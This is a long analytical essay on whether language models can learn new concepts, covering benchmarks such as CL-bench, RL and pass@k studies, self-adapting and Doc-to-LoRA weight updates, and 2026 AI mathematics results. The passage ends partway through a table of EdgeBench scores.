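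Kalamang is new to the model, but the model already knows what nouns, verbs and sentences are. It has to find out how one more language does what hundreds of others do, and it can check its guesses against what makes sense in English. The task doesn't require it to extend what it learns. In linear algebra, the new words stand for new ideas, so matching them to familiar words wouldn't help.

### Invented rules and a missing subject

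*CL-bench*, which Dou and colleagues published in February 2026, tests a wider range of material. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing information that models were unlikely to have seen in training, some of it invented, such as the laws of a fictional country. The 1,899 tasks require models to apply new rules, follow new procedures or work out a pattern from data. Ten models solved 17% of the tasks on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 24%.

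These scores sound worse than they are. The tasks have 31,607 criteria in total, almost 17 each, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of them. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would solve about 24% of the tasks. The failures probably cluster in certain tasks, but a low score is still compatible with a fairly good grasp of the material. Dou and colleagues found that models often went wrong because they ignored or misapplied what was in the context, which is a different problem from being unable to understand it. GPT-5.1 is also about a year old.

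A fictional legal code has new details, but anyone who knows what a law, a fine and an appeal are can read it straight away, so d is small. The invented rules are more like the wholesaler's query language than a new branch of mathematics. High scores on *CL-bench* would therefore show that agents can pick up local knowledge from documents, which is compatible with Byrnes's view about linear algebra.

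A study of AI safety comes closest to the design he has in mind. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wanted to make models that couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon. They removed text related to such weapons from the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models lacked the knowledge, and restoring it took a lot of further training. But when the researchers supplied the missing information in the context window, the models could use it.

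So a model can use at least some material from a subject missing from its training, which counts against the idea that such text must be meaningless to it. But the filter left the rest of biology in place, so the models already understood cells, genes and infections, and the missing material added fairly little to that. The questions also covered what is already known in the field, so the models didn't have to add to it.

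To run Byrnes's study, researchers would have to remove far more from the training data than this study did, and then ask the model for something new. Removing linear algebra and everything that depends on it would take out much of modern physics and statistics, nearly all of machine learning, and a great deal of code. The resulting model would be worse at reasoning in general. If it then failed to extend the textbook, researchers would have to show that the missing concepts caused the failure, rather than the damage from removing so much else.

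## What further training adds to what pretraining stored

Byrnes expects a model to fail to learn linear algebra from a textbook because its weights stay fixed while it reads. But developers change a model's weights after pretraining, mostly through RL, and could keep changing them after release. Since 2025, researchers have debated whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using what pretraining stored.

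### One attempt or many

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts looks incapable if it gets only one. To find out whether it can ever produce a solution, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. They sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. Suppose 2 of 256 attempts are right. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 254/256, or 0.8%. For k = 128, the chosen attempts are all wrong only if both right attempts are among the 128 left out. The chance of that is 128/256 × 127/255, or 25%, so pass@128 is 75%.

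Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
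|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model solved almost three times as many new problems as the base model with one attempt, but fewer than the base model with 256 attempts. The other comparisons mostly showed the same pattern. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 given many attempts. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. The starting model had failed to solve only one of those 20.

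A base model might get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, it had solved 25 of the hardest at least once, and for 24 of these it had produced at least one sound chain of thought. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but that the model also loses the ability to find some others. Part of the loss comes from RL making the model's attempts more alike. Adding randomness to the trained model's output helped a little, but the base model still did better when both were allowed many attempts. In contrast, a model distilled from a stronger one, meaning trained on its reasoning, beat its own base model at every number of attempts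 tested. Further training can therefore extend what a model can do if the new material comes from outside the model.

RL has no such outside source, because it can only reward attempts that the model makes. GRPO, the method in most of these experiments, has the model try each problem several times and gives attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With one right answer in eight, the right attempt scores +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38, and training makes the first more likely and the others less. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem teaches the model nothing. A model that succeeds in 2 of 256 attempts gets at least one right answer in only 6% of such groups.

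Long tasks weaken the distinction between using an ability more reliably and gaining a new one. Suppose a job takes ten steps and a base model gets each right 10% of the time. Given 50 attempts at any one step, it would almost certainly succeed at least once, so by the pass@k standard it can already do every step. But it would get all ten right only once in ten billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model finishes the job 35% of the time. It has learned no new step, but it can now finish a job that the base model couldn't in any realistic number of attempts. An agent that can test its work after each step needs far fewer attempts, though.

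### Teaching a model to combine what it knows

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given much longer RL training would eventually overtake its base model. *ProRL* (2025) argues that it can. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes that study as presenting evidence that prolonged RL lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

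Another reply is that RL has to train on the right tasks. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up functions that transform strings. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, f turns "abc" into "cba", and g(f("abc")) is "cbaa". The model first learned each function separately through next-token training. RL on single functions made it excellent at those but didn't teach it to combine them. After RL on combinations of functions, it could handle combinations it hadn't seen, including longer chains than any in its RL training. The ability also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's separate skills.

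Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Zhao and colleagues did use next-token training to make their small models better at combining skills, but they trained on text written by GPT-4, a much stronger model, so their method was closer to distillation.

Yuan and colleagues also think that comparisons by pass@k can mislead, because RL has little left to add if the base model already solves nearly everything given enough attempts. This is a fair objection to some of Yue and colleagues' tests, including one where the base model reached 96% with 256 attempts. The objection is weaker for the competition problems in the table, since the base model failed almost a third of those and RL still didn't help.

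Training on combinations also helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. A model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of three-problem chains after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practicing those skills separately isn't enough to teach a model to combine them.

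Some combinations are harder to learn than others of the same size. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 8, 5, 3 and 1 can make 12 as (8 − 5) × (3 + 1), which splits into two small tasks of equal size. They can also make 6 as 8 − (5 − (3 × 1)), which nests each bracket inside the last. RL taught models to solve games with more numbers than they had trained on, and to build expressions of shapes they hadn't seen. The models mastered evenly split expressions first, and stayed unreliable on those nested towards the right.

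### Building a shortcut

Abdulsalam and colleagues studied how a model's solutions change when RL improves it beyond its starting ability. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with a few rewriting rules, such as one that turns "b" into "dff" and also works in reverse. The pretraining data showed only single rules, applied one after another. In RL, the model had to reduce long strings to the single letter each had grown from. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

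The model could write at most 256 tokens, and the harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within that limit. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, even though the two hardest levels went beyond anything in its RL training.

It did this by combining rules into shortcuts. If "ae" shrinks to "c", and "bc" shrinks to "a", then "bae" can shrink straight to "a". The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every step the model wrote. Early in RL, the model mostly got better at applying single rules. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single rules at about 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had already used at an earlier stage.

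The model has combined two steps into one rule, "bae" to "a", which it can reuse to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Byrnes could reasonably call this a recombination of two rules the model already had, but it meets, at least in a small way, the test of a new concept that shortens later descriptions. The change is in the weights, but it took thousands of rounds of training, so it doesn't show what an agent does in a working day.

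Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training the model on its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first and then stalled. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that did no harm, and training on the attempt teaches that step too. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear mostly in failures. The researchers found the same kind of gain from RL in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. With 16 attempts after RL, it produced valid short solutions that it had rarely produced with 1,024 attempts before.

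### When there is nothing to reward

*Select and Improve* (2026) seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. It used RL to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems, each of which used the answer to the one before. RL substantially improved performance on these chains if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains. Otherwise RL didn't help, although the models could solve each problem separately. The paper concludes that RL strengthens the ability to combine skills but doesn't create it, and acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

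The conflict may come from where training started. A model will sometimes combine two functions correctly without having practised the combination, and RL can build on those successes. A model that starts with chains of three to five parts may never succeed, so all its attempts score the same and RL has nothing to build on. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, RL alone left accuracy below 3%. A warm-up on worked examples of combinations brought it to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training as in the RL-only run.

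*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers Yue and colleagues' question in its title. A curriculum, or planned order of exercises, is an obvious way to make sure a model has some successes to build on. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, which uses Yuan and colleagues' functions, also finds that models handle new combinations much better after fine-tuning followed by RL than after fine-tuning alone.

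*OMEGA* (2025) uses three kinds of mathematical test that closely match Boden's kinds of creativity. Exploratory problems apply a known skill to harder cases, compositional problems combine two skills, and transformative problems require a different kind of strategy. RL often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed problems that required both. Accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero in most settings.

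Training on code gave a better result for composition. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used RL to train a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The trained model coped well with changed settings and could combine skills it had practised separately, which it could hardly do before RL. The study explains the difference from *OMEGA* by arguing that a programmer can often join two working pieces of a simulation, whereas a mathematical problem that needs two skills may also need an idea about how they connect. But the model still scored near zero on cases that required noticing something new about the motion, such as objects whose paths repeat perfectly.

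These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. RL mostly makes a model more reliable on tasks where it already succeeds occasionally. When the training exercises are ones the model can sometimes solve, RL can also teach it to produce combinations that it almost never produced before. None of these studies shows RL producing a new kind of strategy, though most of them used small models and far less training than the leading AI companies can afford. Yue and colleagues also tested single answers rather than long tasks with tools, and they suggested that training agents with feedback from their environment, as developers now do for coding agents, might overcome the limit they found.

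### Writing a document into the weights

All this training happens before anyone gives the agent a job. A developer could also train the model on what it finds out while working. The web shop's agent, for example, left a note that prices are in tenths of a cent. Training on that sentence alone might only teach the model to repeat it, so researchers usually train on study material made from it, such as the question "What does a stored price of 12500 mean?" and the answer, $12.50.

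*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of data, called "self-edits", which sometimes include settings for the training. The system trains the model on each self-edit, then tests it on questions without showing it the passage. RL rewards the model for the self-edits that led to the best answers, so it learns to write data that teaches it more. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, though the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. Training on the model's own data worked better than training on data written by GPT-4.1.

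*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself to do better at a task later. This could include rewriting its own scaffold, but both SEAL and that study only let the model choose its training data and settings.

Context distillation trains a model to behave as though a document were still in front of it. The same model plays teacher and student. The teacher answers questions with the document c in its context window, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

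KL(p(answer | question, c) ‖ p′(answer | question))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher, and grows as their probabilities differ more. If the teacher gives two possible answers 90% and 10% and the student gives them 30% and 70%, the KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79.

This can take several minutes per document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to predict the result, so that a new document needs no training of its own. The second network reads the document and produces an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights. For each matrix W that it changes, the model uses

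W′ = W + α · B · A

where B and A are two thin matrices and α sets the size of the change. If W has 2,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 20 million numbers. With a "rank" of 8, B has 2,000 × 8 numbers and A has 8 × 10,000, so the adapter needs only 96,000. The second network learned to produce adapters from about three million texts with questions about them.

The table compares three ways to store a long document in the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model. Scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. A score of 100% equals the same model's score with the document in its context window, shortened if necessary to fit.

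| Source of the questions | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation on 25 generated questions | Distillation on the test question itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of encyclopedia articles | 86% | 75% | 90% |
| Documents from several fields | 48% | 53% | 104% |
| Research papers | 53% | 48% | 95% |
| Typical time per document | 0.2 seconds | 7 to 8 minutes | 40 seconds |

The last method needs to know the question in advance, so it shows how much an adapter of this kind can hold rather than what it could achieve in practice. The other two lose up to half of the benefit of having the document. The main gain is speed, which could make updates practical during a task.

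The adapters can also interfere with what the model already knows. Charakorn and colleagues made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the model unrelated factual questions. It scored 0.10, compared with 0.20 when the sentence was in the context window instead. The second network was trained only on questions about its documents, so it may have learned to treat every question as being about the latest one. The researchers think adding unrelated questions to the training would help.

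### What the weights can do that the window can't

A weight update frees the context window and lasts beyond the session. In one test, reading a 128,000-token document in context took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, while using the adapter took less than 50 megabytes. With the adapter, the model also recovered a four-digit number almost perfectly from documents of up to 40,000 tokens, far beyond its 8,000-token window, although the second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens.

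Having the information in the weights also matters for Byrnes's argument about layers, because if training puts a concept into the lower layers, the model can start from it and use the remaining layers for something else.

But context distillation trains the student to copy what the teacher does with the text. If the teacher doesn't understand linear algebra with the textbook in its context window, the student will learn to answer as though it didn't understand it either. A single update of this kind therefore makes an understanding the model already had more convenient to use.

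Repeated updates might let a model learn longer chains of new concepts. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested letting a model learn as much as it can from its context window, turning that into training data, training the model on it, and repeating the process. If a model had enough layers to learn a chain of nine new concepts in one round, it could start the next round with those nine in its weights, and five rounds would take it through a chain of 45.

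This assumes that the model can build on what the update taught it. The experiments with two-step questions give some reason to doubt that, because the models often couldn't combine facts they had only trained on separately. The study material for each round would probably have to include problems that use the new concepts together, and a person or the model would have to write correct ones. The commenter also expected trouble with catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a network learned earlier.

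### Can a model train itself into new ideas?

Byrnes expects that someone will eventually invent a way for machines to learn continually by changing their weights. But he believes that language models cut off from the world can't come up with useful new concepts and train those concepts into themselves, and that open-ended self-distillation won't work. When a commenter asked why not, he declined to argue and said that time would tell. When another commenter cited Doc-to-LoRA as a sign of progress, he called the ideas cool but said they weren't "real" continual learning. The published tests support him on this, since they check whether a model remembers and can use a document that someone else wrote.

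A third participant suggested that the adapters might be too small, and that one with as many parameters as the model itself could hold a new field of knowledge. That would solve the storage problem, but the model would still have to produce something worth storing.

Some people expect periodic fine-tuning on a model's own work to be enough, and Wyeth now leans towards betting on it. One version relies on very long context windows. A commenter estimated that a teacher says about ten million tokens in a year, so a model with a window that long could pick up a great deal about a job. The developer could then add the successful results to a new training run every three or four months. This seems quite likely to succeed for facts about a project, or for habits that tend to work in it.

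It is still unclear whether the gains keep building on one another. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, the model that trained on its own successes stalled, partly because it also copied the mistakes in them. RL did better, but it needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. In programming, tests provide that, but the value of a new concept may not be clear until much later, when someone finds a use for it.

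One can also count the whole succession of versions as the learner. A commenter imagined a cognitive scientist who knows nothing about language models and studies ChatGPT over several years. This scientist would see it try things, receive complaints and corrections, and do better a few months later, much as a person learns from consequences. The learning happens in large steps, from one release to the next. The developers read the complaints and choose the new training data, so one could object that they are doing the learning. The commenter answers by including the developers in the system, as parts that push its learning forward.

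By that definition, ChatGPT has clearly been learning since its first update. But the definition also includes the people who write the new books, papers and code on which each version trains, so the lineage would pick up new concepts even if the models never produced one. Nor would this kind of learning help the agent in the web shop much. The next version will still need the note that the shop keeps its prices in tenths of a cent, unless the developer trains it on the shop's records.

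## New mathematics as a test of new concepts

A model that could only recombine what it had read might still prove new theorems if known methods were enough, but it wouldn't add to the concepts that mathematicians use. In March 2026, Byrnes wrote in the comments under *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that mathematicians seem to agree that models have not been coming up with new and useful conceptual frames, despite their impressive achievements. He counts this as evidence that a model gets its understanding from pretraining. AI systems have produced a great deal of mathematics since then, so his claim needs checking again.

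### What AI systems have proved

The most controlled evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes its benchmark of 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who keeps a website recording which Erdős problems are still open, chose them from the 652 open in August, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%).

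That was in September. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, mostly by an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven.

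Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), citing an article in The Verge, reports that OpenAI had 719 manuscripts and Lean proofs for 300 main results. Within two days OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Even the 300 need some human checking. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet done so. Epoch avoided this difficulty by finalizing the Lean statements before any model started work.

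An earlier OpenAI result shows another way a Lean proof can mislead. In September the company announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found they don't match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who reads such a paper for new ideas may therefore be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

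The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several Lean checkers within a day, and it passed. The table shows how far people had checked the main claims by late November. It includes three that OpenAI made on 26 October: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture about rotating needles in any number of dimensions, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be, and a proof that the Yang–Mills theory used in physics is mathematically sound.

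| Result | What supports it | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Two Erdős problems in Epoch's run | Lean proofs of statements fixed beforehand | Nothing, if the checking software works |
| OpenAI's release of 6 October | Lean proofs of 300 main results | Outside confirmation of the statements, and checks on everything else |
| Riemann Hypothesis | A Lean proof that passed several checkers | Outside confirmation of the statement, and a readable explanation |
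| Kakeya conjecture, Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI's published output | Experts' verdicts |
| Yang–Mills | OpenAI's word | The 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI is withholding |

All of this concerns whether the results are true. To find out whether they contain new concepts, someone has to understand the proofs.

### Points one unit apart

In the unit-distance problem, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives surprisingly many such pairs. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point deep inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 points exactly one unit away.

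The reason 65 works so well has to do with factors. In the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where i² = −1, the primes 5 and 13 split further:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Taking one factor from each gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which give the two sums of squares. A number with more prime factors of this kind allows more choices, so larger grids can have more neighbours per point. But the number of neighbours grows very slowly as the grid gets bigger, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

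In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Its counterexample uses algebraic number theory, which studies larger number systems than the Gaussian integers. According to the website TensorFeed, the model used class field towers, sequences of number systems each built from the one before. The larger systems presumably play the same role in the counterexample as the Gaussian integers do in the grid, but with more ways to choose the factors.

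*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) treats this as a new use of a known technique. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, and people who knew the relevant number theory had no particular reason to work on it. Schneier thinks these experts would probably have found a counterexample if they had looked for one. He still considers the discovery creative, because recognising an unexpected connection between subjects is a form of creativity. In Boden's terms, this would be combinational creativity.

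Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a similar assessment in September. In *Daniel Litt*, Li and Litt (2026) call the unit-distance result impressive. They say that models are good at combining known techniques but still struggle to build theories and identify the right questions. So at the end of the summer, mathematicians' judgements still supported Byrnes's claim, at least on theory building.

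### A boundary for the zeros

The October release included a harder case. The Riemann Hypothesis is about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where this sum doesn't converge. The places where the function is zero determine how irregularly the primes are distributed. Leaving aside some well-understood zeros, the hypothesis says that all of them have real part ½. A weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, says only that there is some fixed boundary θ below 1 that no zero lies beyond. If so, the usual estimate for the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most about x^θ, ignoring factors that grow slowly.

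kwnorton, in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, explains that one OpenAI manuscript claims a boundary of 7/8 and another a weaker one of 11/12. There are roughly 10⁴⁶ primes below 10⁴⁸. The error in the estimate would be around 10⁴⁴ with a boundary of 11/12, 10⁴² with 7/8 and 10²⁴ under the full hypothesis. The new result is therefore a long way from the full one, but nobody had previously established any fixed boundary at all.

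Mathematicians were amazed. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent ones by AI. But a Fields Medal rewards difficulty and importance as well as new concepts, and the proof has clear ancestors. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* says that it draws on techniques by several mathematicians, including its own Alexander Dunn, who developed some of them with Maksym Radziwiłł. Dunn believes the 11/12 version is correct, though he and others were still reviewing it in late October. (A person also edited that version to make it easier to read.)

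### One mathematician's trick

The most informative comment on where the October proofs got their ideas comes from Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses. Sauer says mathematicians are supposed to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. One of his is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat close up) with a related object made of many layers. The construction comes from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods, and Sauer uses it where nobody expects it. He relied on it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended.

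Sauer found his trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative". The model had applied a published technique where its inventor had not, which fits Byrnes's account of recombination very well and also fits Sauer's account of how he himself works.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is more generous. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas", which he expects mathematicians to put to other uses once they understand them. He wrote this within days of the release, when nobody could have read most of the papers, so it is better evidence of what he expected than of what the papers contain. A clever idea for one proof is also not necessarily a new concept.

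### What an absence of new concepts would show

If the experts eventually agree that the October proofs contain no new concepts, Byrnes would have been right about the mathematics, but this would be weak evidence that models can't learn. Most human theorems also combine known methods. A doctoral student may spend four years learning a field and still prove a theorem with tools from three existing papers.

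The absence of new concepts is somewhat stronger evidence because the release is large. If one human paper in a hundred introduced a concept that others later used, and the 372 results were like human papers, the chance that none of them would contain such a concept would be 0.99³⁷², or about 2%. If the rate were one in a thousand, the chance would be 69%. Nobody knows the real rate, and it is probably higher for solutions to famous problems than for ordinary papers.

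OpenAI and Epoch also didn't ask their models for new concepts; they gave them problems that people had already stated. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the collection of reactions, points out that mathematicians also have to come up with good conjectures. Lean can check whether a proof works, but not whether a definition is worth having. When a commenter suggested that a Lean-based system resembled human mathematical progress, Byrnes replied that people had been doing mathematics long before proof assistants, so they must have some other way to judge their ideas.

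### What a famous proof would show

A proof of an old conjecture is weak evidence in the other direction. The conjecture may have stayed open because it needed a new idea, or because nobody with the right knowledge tried the right approach, as Schneier believes happened with unit distances. It may also have been solved already. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Epoch guards against this by using problems that were open in August 2026 and models whose training data end before any of the solutions appeared.

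Search can explain some results too. Schneier thinks a model found its counterexample to another well-known claim, the Jacobian conjecture, by combining trained intuition with extensive computation. The counterexample was easy to check. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, so this kind of search can't be the main explanation for that release.

The Riemann Hypothesis looks like the best candidate for a problem whose proof would need a new concept. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems because they are fairly sure a solution requires either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Byrnes and his critics disagree about these two alternatives, and a proof could come from either one.

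Alpöge can't yet say whether Claude found new concepts or recombined known ones. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He admits that he isn't yet an expert on Claude's part of the argument. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof is correct, but a proof can be correct without using new ideas. The proof's length doesn't show how new its ideas are either, because a Lean proof spells out steps that a mathematician would skip. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a 900-page draft proof without AI. If both proofs are correct, mathematicians can compare the ideas a person needed with the ones Claude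 used.

### What a new concept looks like

The number theory behind the unit-distance disproof contains a good example. In the number system made from whole numbers and √−5, the number 6 factors in two different ways:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

None of these four factors splits any further, so factorisation into primes, which works for ordinary whole numbers, fails here. Ernst Kummer introduced "ideal numbers" in the 1840s to fix this, and Richard Dedekind later developed them into ideals. Every ideal in such a system factors into prime ideals in only one way. Mathematicians adopted the definition because a single theorem about ideals replaced a great deal of work on particular cases. Class field towers depend on ideals, so the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture used a concept that people had created for other purposes.

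Similarly, a new concept from a model would be a definition that other people or models start to use because it makes later proofs shorter. Being new isn't enough. One sceptic remarked that a short script could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and that some would probably be both new and useful. The sceptic would be impressed by something like the first definition of curvature, and alarmed by a model that produced concepts as good as a human scientist's at a similar rate. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) proposes a related standard for science, an idea that makes people say "I get it now" when it is explained and that they can then build on.

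There is some early evidence of reuse. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, says that the unit-distance disproof had already inspired further work. But OpenAI made the model, and people can reuse a construction without adopting a new concept. It is much too early to judge whether the October papers will be reused. Henry Wilton, who works on several of the problems, expects that checking and digesting the proofs in his area alone will take months. Some of the papers are also very badly written. One mathematician said he would have thrown a certain paper straight in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor. A useful definition in a paper like that could go unnoticed.

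If someone does find a new concept, it will be strong evidence against Byrnes's view that a model with fixed weights can't form one in its context window and use it there to finish a proof. The October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, according to Leech and colleagues. But the model would have used the concept only once, while Dedekind's ideals became important over decades, as mathematicians learned to think with them and used them to define further concepts.

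## How to test for learning, and how to read capability results

A finished proof or program shows what a system could do by the end of its work. Testing whether it learned along the way also requires knowing what it could do at the start. If an agent fixes the web shop's tenth billing fault in ten minutes, it may have learned from the first nine, or it may have been able to fix the tenth that quickly all along. Giving the tenth fault to a fresh copy of the agent that hasn't seen the others would help distinguish these possibilities. METR's suite scores only the finished work, so it doesn't make this comparison.

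### Getting better with experience

An agent that does better when given more time isn't necessarily learning, because more time also allows more attempts. As with pass@k, the best of several attempts tends to beat a single one even if the agent remembers nothing between them.

Here are two imaginary agents that each make six attempts at a task scored from 0 to 100:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Best |
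|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 20 | 60 | 25 | 35 | 20 | 60 |
| Agent B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 60 |

Agents A and B both finish with a best score of 60. A's average falls from 37 in its first three attempts to 27 in its last three, while B's rises from 30 to 53, so only B seems to improve with experience. To check, an experimenter could delete both agents' notes and history before a seventh attempt. If that's right, B should drop back to about 20, and A should do no worse than before.

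*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) is a much larger test of this kind. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts' recorded effort averaged 57 hours per task. An agent works for at least 12 hours. For feedback, it can run its own tests at any time, and it can submit its work to a judge that runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The system also scores the unfinished work at regular intervals without telling the agent, so the researchers can track progress between submissions.

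| Model | Score after 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
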